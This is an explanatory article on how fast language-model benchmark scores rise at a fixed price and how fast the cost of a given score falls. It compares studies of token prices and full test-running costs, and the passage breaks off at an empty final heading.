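# Language model benchmark scores at a fixed price: how fast they rise, and when a benchmark is saturated

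## What it means to hold the price fixed

People use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Developers quote scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose one. Benchmarks also inform policy and regulation, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

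Scores have climbed steeply since 2023, partly because of better models and partly because of higher spending. A recent model can work on a question for much longer before it answers. The customer pays for that work, and on many tasks more of it gives a better answer. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI discussed this alongside how quickly any given level of performance gets cheaper. A chart of record scores over time mixes these two trends. Holding the price fixed means finding the best score available at each date for no more than a given sum.

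Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature:

- MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, also with four options, so that guessing scores about 25%.
- AIME-style mathematics means problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, or from practice papers that imitate it.
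- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the project's own tests decide whether the fix works.
- ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples.
- Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions that specialists wrote across many academic fields.

### What an answer costs

Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The companies that sell access charge per million tokens, with one rate for input (the question and any accompanying documents) and a higher one for output. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave rates of $8 for input and $40 for output for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's top model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same rates for that model, Astra's main rival. Both companies charge far less for cached input,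 which is text they processed in an earlier request and kept. OpenAI's cached rate is $0.40 per million tokens and Anthropic's is $0.20.

Much of the output never reaches the customer. A reasoning model produces a stretch of intermediate working before its visible answer, and OpenAI hides these reasoning tokens but bills them as output. The company puts their number at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per answer. Leaving caching aside, the bill for one question is therefore

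cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + visible output tokens) × output price.

The running cost is the total cost of running a model on a whole benchmark, which analysts report per run or per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reports the cost per task for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. It divides the total bill by the number of tasks and counts cached tokens at their own rate. Cached tokens matter a great deal when a model works through a software bug in many steps and rereads the same files at each one, but hardly at all for a short science question.

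A buyer can learn surprisingly little about running cost from the price per token. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash one AIME problem about lottery odds. Both models solved it, with visible answers of nearly the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's output cost more, about 3.7 cents, even though its rate was only $3 per million.

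Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine benchmarks and compared every pair of models on each benchmark. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. When the researchers excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, about 70% of these reversals disappeared. They had set every model to its maximum reasoning level, so the figures describe the expensive end of normal use, and reversals might be less common for customers who ask for brief reasoning.

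Token prices and the cost per task can also diverge from one version of a model to the next. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the input and output prices the same and cut the price of reading cached input by 75%. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task at the highest setting rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The new model also scored four points higher. Someone looking only at the price list would see a better model at a lower price, even though it cost more to use.

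A model can have several list prices at once. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours, and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and each company that hosts the model sets its own price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the cheapest provider's price on each date. All of these prices include the seller's margin, so a fall may come from competition as well as from better chips or software.

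### Effort, harness and the frontier

Most reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort. Higher settings make the same model think for longer before it answers, which costs more. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings. The highest used eleven times as many output tokens as the lowest, and index scores ranged from 58 to 66. The last step up in effort gained the least per dollar, raising the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. A score for Fable 5.1 is therefore well defined only if the effort setting is stated. For this reason, Epoch AI's researchers treat each effort level as a separate entry in their data.

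The harness is the software around the model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. It affects both the score and the cost. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a shared repository of test results, gives an example from CocoaBench, a test of AI agents. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in two different harnesses, but the run cost $111 in one and $166 in the other. In a third harness it scored 36.6% and the run cost $342. A better harness can also raise the score while lowering the cost. *JIT-Agent* (2026), which presents software that builds a harness to suit the task, reports a gain of 4.7 points on a search benchmark at about half the cost of the best fixed harness, using the same model.

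A harness can also raise its score by spending more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that extra calls to the model can raise the pass rate even when the harness is no better designed, and that "one run" may mean a single response or a tree of dozens of calls. Unless the tester keeps the harness constant, any trend in scores at a fixed price partly reflects changes in harnesses.

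Once cost and score are recorded for each combination of model, effort and harness, one can plot the combinations with cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Gundlach and colleagues call a model dominated if some other model scores at least as high at no greater cost, and is strictly better on one of the two. The remaining models form the cost-accuracy frontier (economists would say Pareto frontier), a line that climbs from cheap and weak to expensive and strong. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded cost and accuracy for agents on nine benchmarks and found that, on average, fewer than a third of the tested models were on the frontier. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks. A single model can also fill a long stretch of the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that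 every effort level of GPT-6 Astra, from $0.82 to $3.26 a task, was on the index's frontier at its release.

### Two ways to read a moving frontier

As new models arrive and prices fall, the frontier moves up and to the left. As an invented example, suppose the frontier has three points in the first year, and a year later each score costs a tenth as much.

| Score | Price per task, first year (invented) | Price per task, a year later (invented) |
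|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| 55% | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 70% | $1.00 | $0.10 |

Reading across the table's row for 55% gives the price of a fixed score, which has fallen from ten cents per task to one cent. Finding $0.10 in both columns gives the score at a fixed price, which has risen from 55% to 70%. Both changes reflect the same movement of the same line.

Researchers quote the fall in the price of a fixed score either as a yearly factor F (ten, in the example) or as a halving time H, the number of months in which the price falls by half. To convert one into the other:

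H = 12 × ln 2 / ln F and F = 2^(12/H).

A tenfold fall per year is a halving time of 3.6 months, and a threefold fall is one of 7.6 months. When halving times are short, small differences between them make large differences in the yearly factor. For example, the LessWrong forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a rate that corresponds to a factor of roughly 64 per year, but a halving time of three months would correspond to a factor of 16.

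To get from the fall in price to the gain in score, one also needs the slope of the frontier. In the invented example each tenfold increase in spending buys 15 more points, so a tenfold fall in price is worth 15 points at a fixed budget. In general,

gain in score = (points per tenfold increase in spending) × log10 F.

On a flatter frontier, where spending ten times as much raises the score by only 5 points, the same tenfold fall in price would add only 5 points. Two benchmarks can therefore show the same fall in price but very different gains in score.

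Real slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI measured the frontier in seconds of runtime instead of dollars, using tests it ran in 2025. Halving the error rate took 6.0 times the runtime on GPQA Diamond, 2.8 times on mock AIME papers and 1.7 times on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. If dollars behaved like seconds (they may not, since a slow model can be cheap), a tenfold price fall would cut errors at a fixed budget to about two fifths of their previous level on GPQA Diamond and to a twentieth on MATH Level 5.

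The simple formula also assumes that the whole frontier shifts by the same factor, but Gundlach and colleagues find that prices fell faster for high scores than for low ones. Also, shifting the frontier to the left doesn't give the scores at the top of the price range. In the table, the score that $1 buys in the second year is unknown because nobody tested a $10 model in the first.

### Near the ceiling

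Percentage points are an awkward unit for high scores, because going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of the errors. Many analyses therefore convert a score p, written as a fraction, to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%.

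Gundlach and colleagues use log-odds because a score cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, and because earlier work suggests that in the middle of that range it rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing spent. The invented frontier follows this pattern, gaining a little over 0.6 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, it would reach 81% for $10, 89% for $100 and 94% for $1,000. A tenfold fall in price would raise the ten-cent score from 55% to 70%, but the $100 score only from 89% to 94%. The technical progress is the same in both cases, but it appears to slow near the top when measured in percentage points.

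Log-odds correct only some of the distortions at the ends of the scale. They treat 100% as the highest score a perfect solver could get. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver will score about 95%, and the frontier flattens there however cheap the models become. At the other end, random guessing on a four-option test gives log-odds of about −1.1, which can be mistaken for some ability.

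A benchmark is saturated when the top models score close to the maximum and cannot be reliably told apart. The score at a fixed price then has almost no room to rise, at least at high prices. The price of a fixed score can keep falling for years afterwards, as smaller and cheaper models reach scores that only the best models once reached. A saturated benchmark can therefore still yield a good price series, though the series then tracks the price of an ability that is no longer near the state of the art.

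## Evidence from published token prices

An analyst can estimate how fast AI gets cheaper without running new tests, by looking up the cheapest model on sale at each date that reaches a given score. Developers publish their prices per token, and scores are public too. The investor Appenzeller (2024) made an early estimate in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He found that the price of a constant MMLU score fell by a factor of ten each year.

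### Epoch AI's study of six benchmarks

In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the mathematics tests MATH-500 and MATH Level 5, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers. Whenever a model beat all earlier scores on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, the researchers went through later models in order of release and kept each one that reached it at a lower price than any before. If this gave at least four prices, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the prices over time. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in price.

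The price is a weighted average of three parts input to one part output. Across all benchmarks and thresholds, it fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, with a median of 50. For the score of the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, 33%, the figure was 40 times a year. Six models set successive low prices at that level:

| Release | Model | Score | Listed price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
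|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Over the 21 months (1.75 years) in the table, the listed price fell by a factor of about 312. The endpoints alone therefore give a fall of about 27-fold per year (312^(1/1.75)). The fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08, a factor of about 660, or about 41-fold per year. The fit is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's listed price and ends below Phi 4's. The decline was uneven, with the listed price falling from $15 to 13 cents in six months and then by only one more cent in the next seven.

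GPT-4's score is also an odd level to track because it is only 8 points above the score expected from guessing, and the standard error of Epoch AI's scores on this test is around 3 points. Epoch AI also had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and assumed that it matched the June version. But the estimate doesn't depend much on this level. At a score of 50%, well above the guessing score, the fitted price falls 47-fold a year.

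The range from 9 to 900 is largely due to differences in the series' lengths and starting points. The yearly factors below follow from Epoch AI's listed and fitted prices.

| Level | Period | Models | Listed price | Yearly fall from endpoints | Yearly fall from fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 68% | March 2023 to October 2024 | 6 | $2.00 to $0.07 | 8-fold | 9-fold |
| GPQA Diamond, 33% | March 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 27-fold | 41-fold |
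| GPQA Diamond, 50% | November 2023 to December 2024 | 6 | $15.00 to $0.12 | 80-fold | 47-fold |
| GPQA Diamond, 53% | May to December 2024 | 4 | $7.50 to $0.12 | about 1,200-fold | about 900-fold |

The price of a 53% score fell about 62-fold in seven months. The figure of 900-fold per year is an extrapolation, based on the same pace continuing for another five months.

The slow end is just as sensitive. Lowering the MMLU threshold from 68% to 64.8% adds only one entry, GPT-3.5 at $20 in November 2022, but raises the fitted price decline from about 9-fold to about 16-fold a year. Tsinghua University reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level models fell from the same $20 at the end of 2022 to 1/266 of that by August 2024, or nearly 30-fold a year.

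Epoch AI also found that prices had fallen faster recently. When the researchers excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, including at performance levels that models had reached earlier. They warned that the fastest declines were too recent to rely on. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the result much more loosely, as a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

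### What ten cents buys

Most of this literature reports the price of a fixed score, but *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) also reports the score at a fixed price. The study tested 97 models on about 900 four-option questions about teaching methods, taken from exams for Chilean teachers, and plotted the best score available at each token price on several dates. For $0.10 per million input tokens, the best available score was 50% in April 2024, 70% in November 2024 and 82% in June 2025.

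The score rose 20 percentage points in the first seven months and 12 in the next seven. In log-odds, the gains were 0.85 and 0.67, so progress slowed less than it appears to in percentage points.

The same chart also shows how prices fell. In April 2024 the top score was 76%, from Claude 3 Opus at $15 per million input tokens. By June 2025 the small open-weight model Qwen 3 8B scored 74% for 3.5 cents, less than 1/400 of the price. A stricter comparison uses the 82% available for ten cents, because that score exceeds Claude 3 Opus's. Ten cents is 1/150 of the old price, and a 150-fold fall in 14 months is about 70-fold a year. That rate is somewhat above Epoch AI's median, on a test that Epoch AI did not use.

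Buyers get these gains only if they choose well. Scores differed by around 20 points among models at roughly the same price, which is as much as the best score available for ten cents rose between April and November 2024. A customer who picked a weak model in November could easily have ended up with a score no higher than a careful customer got in April.

Lelièvre and colleagues count only the price of input tokens, because their prompt asks for a single letter as the answer. This is reasonable for ordinary models, but many of the top scorers were reasoning models, and the chart leaves out the cost of their hidden reasoning. The June 2025 frontier therefore looks cheaper than it was.

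### Cheaper models or better ones

Other researchers who tracked token prices without holding quality fixed found much slower falls. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted 60 price records into three tiers and fitted an exponential decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (a 1.9-fold fall per year), every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years among flagships (a 1.2-fold fall per year). The fits explain only 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation in log price, respectively.

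Half-lives like these measure what companies charge for a class of product, and the product keeps improving. Du illustrates the middle tier with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was priced at $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at $10, GPT-4o at $5 and GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. That 15-fold fall in 25 months doesn't account for GPT-4.1 being a much better model than GPT-4. Du also sorts models partly by price, with flagships starting at $5 per million input tokens. When a kind of model becomes cheap, it can move to a lower tier, and the original tier's series then leaves out its price fall.

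In a separate analysis of the price-quality frontier, Du does hold quality constant and finds that the cost fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is about a sixfold drop per year, with a halving time of under five months. The quality score is a rough composite, but the difference from the half-lives is large enough that it would remain even if the score were considerably off.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models, to show how sellers' pricing produces this pattern. Closed models mostly stay at their launch price, and their successors tend to launch at a similar price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The price of the best performance available in 2023 fell about a thousandfold over the two and a half years of data, or roughly 16-fold a year. Yet the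 average price customers paid per token stayed about the same, because they moved to better models.

A statistical agency that tracked each model's own price would miss most of the fall in the price of a given capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that an index built this way fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A second index adjusts for quality, using a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks and a regression to estimate how the price of a given capability changes each month. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of its total fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed in those months.

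A fall of 40% a year is much smaller than a 40-fold fall each year. This is partly because Zhu's regression covers all the models on sale, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest one that qualifies. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed capability threshold, and its price fell by only 37% a year when the threshold was the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% when it was the 75th percentile.

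The starting points probably matter more. Each of Epoch AI's series begins with a model that has just set a record, when no other model can match it and its price is often high. Zhu's thresholds are in the middle and upper part of an established market, and 14 and 7 models already met them in the first month. Competition had presumably already removed much of the early premium. The periods also differ, and prices may have fallen more slowly after 2024. From January to July 2026, Zhu's quality-adjusted index didn't fall (+0.05 in logs, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28).

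### Weak points in the design

Epoch AI's trends are far from independent. Its table contains 21 combinations of benchmark and threshold, but they draw on only 36 distinct price observations. Microsoft's small model Phi 4, at 12 cents, is the last point in nine of the 21. A mistake in its price or an inflated score would tilt all nine lines, and each line has so few points (four to nine) that one error can change its slope considerably.

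The choice of thresholds pushes the estimates upward. A score becomes a threshold only if some model set a record there, so each price series starts near a peak. Requiring at least four successive low prices then excludes thresholds where the price has seldom fallen. The estimates are also biased downward, because the cheapest qualifying model often scores far above the threshold. Phi 4, for example, scored 53% where 33% was required. A weaker model missing from the data might have met the threshold at a lower price. I expect the upward biases to be larger for the short series from 2024, but Epoch AI's data aren't enough to tell.

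The weights in the blended price matter less, although a 3:1 mix suits a chatbot that reads long documents better than a model that reasons at length. When Zhu changed the mix to 1:1, his yearly rate fell from 0.50 in logs to 0.44, and with a 10:1 mix it rose to 0.57.

The scores are a bigger worry, because Epoch AI used developers' own scores where independent results were missing. Its researchers also note that developers may train on benchmark questions or tailor training to a known test, and that this tailoring seems to have become more common since 2024. Measured prices began falling faster at the same time, so some of the acceleration could come from small models that do well on the tests and less well elsewhere.

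Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his capability scale because their results differed between older and newer models in a way that fits leaked test questions. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models. But under one standard correction for measurement error, it cut the estimated yearly fall in price from 53% to 30% (from 0.75 to 0.35 in logs). A modest distortion in the gaps between models can therefore halve the estimated trend even if it barely affects their ranking.

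Models with equal scores may also differ in ways that customers care about. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence, yet handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Many buyers paid about ten times as much for closed models, which suggests they did not see the two as equivalent. The price of a fixed score can therefore fall faster than the price of a model that customers would accept as a replacement.

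### Tokens per answer

The most serious objection is that a price per token ignores how many tokens a model uses. Over a year,

yearly fall in cost per answer = yearly fall in token price ÷ yearly growth in tokens per answer.

If token prices fall 40-fold in a year but the new cheapest qualifying model uses ten times as many tokens as the old one, the cost of an answer falls only fourfold. A tenfold increase in tokens is quite possible when a reasoning model replaces an ordinary one, since even the two reasoning models in Chen and colleagues' lottery example differed 25-fold in token use.

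Epoch AI dealt with this by excluding reasoning models. It also checked six of its trends against the actual cost of running its tests, and found broadly similar falls. The largest gap was for models matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. For non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024, the fall in token prices was therefore a fair guide to the fall in actual costs, within a factor of about two.

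That reassurance applies only to the period the data cover. Reasoning models have since reached the top scores on most benchmarks. A method that excludes them cannot track the price of scores that only they reach, though including them based on token price alone would be worse.

Zhu tried to extend his index to the price of a completed task but could not establish any quality-adjusted decline. His test was weak because he had to apply token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all earlier months, and because it covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's September 2026 study of full running costs. Gundlach and colleagues used the cost of whole benchmark runs and estimated a decline by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, well below Epoch AI's median of 50 for token prices.

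## Evidence from the full cost of running a test

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 used 44 million tokens on a set of seven benchmarks, while its non-reasoning model GPT-4o used 5.5 million, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. Several researchers have accounted for such differences by recording the total cost of each test run and tracking the cost of the cheapest run that reaches a given score. Their comparisons can include reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out of its 2025 study of token prices.

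### A thirteenfold fall per year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which Roodman wrote with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, is the broadest of these studies. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates since 2023. On average, this cost fell by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, it falls about 13-fold per year, to 8% of its starting value (0.53⁴).

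*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the report and gives separate rates for different kinds of task. It also shows how the rate depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The halving times below are calculated from the paper's quarterly rates.

| Scores included | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Halving time |
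|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 3.7–4.2 months |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8–3.0 months |
| Any benchmark, score just reached | 66% | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| Any benchmark, score reached two years ago | 32% | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

The rates for games and mathematics are close, at least compared with the range from 9 to 900 in Epoch AI's token-price data. The age of the score affects the rate much more. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium when its model is the first to reach a level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

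The average rate of 13-fold a year is therefore a poor predictor of how fast the cost of reaching any particular score falls. If the yearly rate slows steadily (in logs) from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the two years after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls about 350-fold in that time, compared with only 169-fold at the average rate.

In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost fell even faster. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The cost of running all 198 questions fell from about $59 to 8 cents. Roodman and Bye report a 725-fold fall (the rounded prices give 750-fold), or more than 80-fold per year. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so the fall in this example is about 15 times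 as large.

The model and the score in the example are both unclear. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on that day and o3 itself in April. If the 30-cent figure is for o3, the price fell over about 15 months, at a rate of nearly 200-fold per year. The example gives the score as 75%, but TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives the study's main threshold on GPQA Diamond as 81.25%. The two figures would agree if the 75% were corrected for guessing, because a model that knows the answers to 75% of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score 75% + 25%/4 = 81.25% on average.

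The decline was also uneven. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A trend line through those data gives a rate of decline that is too fast for the first period and too slow for the second.

Roodman and Bye consider their numbers reasonably representative but not exact. According to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Epoch AI also cautions that developers may have trained some models to do well on the benchmarks, and that three years of data are too little to determine every trend precisely.

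### Comparison with older technologies

Roodman and Bye found no other transformative technology whose cost fell as fast as the cost of a given AI score, which fell about 12-fold in one year. Lithium battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or 1.15-fold per year. At that rate, a 12-fold fall takes 18 years. Roodman and Bye compare logarithmic rates, so they say AI is getting cheaper 18 times faster than batteries did.

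The periods in the table come from Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the halving times follow from the ratios.

| Technology | Period | AI's rate as a multiple of this one | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2021–2026 | 1 | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 4.9 years |
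| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 15 years |

The AI series is much shorter than the others, and the part before 2023 relies on coarser evidence. The AI average also keeps adding newly reached scores, whose costs are falling fastest, whereas a kilowatt-hour was the same good in 1973 as in 1892. A stricter comparison would use only scores that models reached two years earlier, whose cost falls 4.7-fold per year. AI would still be at the top of the table, though by a smaller margin, with more than twice the rate for DNA sequencing and about 11 times the rate for batteries.

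### WeirdML and the choice of regression

WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. A model has five calls per problem to write code and revise it in response to feedback. In mid-2025 the benchmark's developers ran all the major models still available, going back to the GPT-4 of June 2023, and recorded the average cost per task. For each month, they then found the cheapest model that reached each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps.

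GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched its score for about $0.0014, which is 430 times less. The yearly rate of decline depends on which date is used for the second price. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, 18 months after that version of GPT-4, so by release dates the price fell 57-fold per year. But the $0.0014 price is from mid-2025. If no host offered the model at that price before then, the decline took two years, a rate of about 21-fold per year.

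The developers acknowledge that they applied mid-2025 prices to earlier dates. This is usually harmless for closed models, whose prices seldom change, but less so for open-weight models. The developers expect the error to be small because open-weight models have little influence on their data before 2025.

To get a single rate, they pooled the monthly costs for all accuracy levels and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time. They fitted the line in three ways and repeated the analysis with published results from Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 difficult programming exercises in six languages.

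| What the fitted line assumes | WeirdML halving time | WeirdML fall per year | Aider halving time | Aider fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only costs contain errors | 2.37 months | 33-fold | 2.43 months | 31-fold |
| Costs and dates both contain errors | 1.99 months | 65-fold | 1.41 months | 365-fold |
| Only dates contain errors | 1.67 months | 146-fold | 1.03 months | 3,200-fold |

The yearly factors for WeirdML differ more than fourfold, although the halving times look similar. The three methods disagree because of scatter in the data, and would give the same answer if every point lay exactly on a line. With scatter, treating the dates as the source of error makes the line steeper by a factor of 1/r², where r² is the share of the variation in log cost that a straight line in time explains. Dividing the shortest halving time by the longest therefore gives r², which is about 0.70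 for WeirdML (1.67/2.37) and about 0.42 for Aider Polyglot (1.03/2.43).

The developers chose 1.99 months as their headline figure, but there is a better case for 2.37. Calendar dates are exact, so most of the error should be in the costs, as ordinary regression assumes. The date on which a score first becomes available is arguably partly luck, because it depends on who releases a model first, but allowing for that requires a guess about the size of the error. The developers assumed two months of error in the dates for every factor of two in the costs.

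The Aider Polyglot results also support the slower estimate. Ordinary regression gives nearly the same rate on both benchmarks, 33-fold and 31-fold, while the other methods give very different rates because the Aider data are noisier. The agreement is only rough support, since the Aider results go back about a year and omit many small models that could probably have reached the lower scores more cheaply.

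As in Epoch AI's token-price data, one cheap model can set the price at several levels at once. Here, its price also repeats every month until a cheaper model appears. The developers therefore did not calculate an error bar that treats the levels as independent.

### The expensive first model

Like Epoch AI's token-price series, these series start with the first model to reach a score. That model is usually expensive, and is often a flagship that can do much more than the score requires. The first large fall in price may then come from a cheaper model that was already almost ready.

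Suppose the underlying cost of a score falls fivefold per year, but the first model to reach it costs ten times as much as that trend implies. The price would then fall 50-fold in the first year. Over two years it would fall 250-fold, or about 16-fold per year, and over three years about 11-fold per year. The starting premium therefore distorts short series most. It should distort a regression on monthly prices less, because the regression gives the first price less weight.

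The order of releases can affect the measured fall in price as much as the technology does. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini together in September 2024. WeirdML's developers point out that if o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the price series for a 35% score would have begun with a huge one-day fall. They sampled prices monthly to reduce such effects.

Missing models can have a similar effect. WeirdML could only test models that companies still offered in 2025. If a company had withdrawn a cheap model that once reached some score, the series for that score would begin too late or at too high a price.

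The starting premium belongs in a measure of what customers pay, because those who needed the score on the first day paid the high price and those who waited saved money. But it biases a measure of technical progress, because it disappears when a competitor arrives.

The premium also helps to reconcile WeirdML's 33-fold fall with Epoch AI's 13-fold. If the decline slows steadily, as assumed above, Roodman and Bye's figures imply that the cost of a score falls about 37-fold in its first year and about 19-fold per year over its first two. WeirdML's rate is between these two figures, and its data cover only about two years, so most of its scores had been reached recently. The two studies may therefore have measured the same decline at different ages.

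*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from the consultancy CatalystNeuro, gives a similar third estimate, using the cost per task that Artificial Analysis measures. It finds that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and that the decline is accelerating. The decline would appear to accelerate if the later data contained more newly reached scores, but it would also do so if progress were getting faster.

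### The cost of a correct answer

The framework in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) avoids fixed scores altogether. It uses the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average and pays for all of them. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 20% of the time, while another costs 10 cents and is right 80% of the time. Their costs-of-pass are 5 cents and 12.5 cents, so the weaker model is the better buy, but only if the user can easily recognise a correct answer. Someone can run a program's tests after every attempt, but few people can check a graduate-level chemistry answer so easily.

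Cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold per year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold per year on the 2024 AIME, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The corresponding halving times are 2.6 and 7.1 months. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for a fixed score, because they reflect both lower prices and higher accuracy. A model that improves from 40% to 80% accuracy at the same cost per attempt halves its cost-of-pass, but improving from 80% to 100% reduces it by only a fifth. Once a model does well on a test, nearly all further gains therefore have to come from cheaper attempts.

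The gap between the two mathematics tests may be due to the kinds of model each one needed. *Cost-of-Pass* attributes progress on basic quantitative tasks mainly to lightweight models, on knowledge-intensive tasks to large models, and on complex quantitative tasks to reasoning models. A small model that answers briefly can be very cheap to run. When the study came out in early 2025, reasoning models were new and used many tokens, which would have slowed the fall in cost on a hard contest such as AIME. Roodman and Bye's faster rate for mathematics comes from data that run into 2026, by which time developers had released many cheaper reasoning models.

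The study also tested whether users could lower the cost-of-pass by using existing models differently. In majority voting, the user asks for several answers and takes the most common one. In self-refinement, the model revises its own answer. Neither was usually worth the cost. Five votes cost five times as much as one, so they lower the cost-of-pass only if they make the success rate more than five times as high, which is impossible for a model that is already right more than 20% of the time. A method called TALE-EP, which takes the token budget into account, was more promising, but better models were the main source of savings.

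### Where the savings come from

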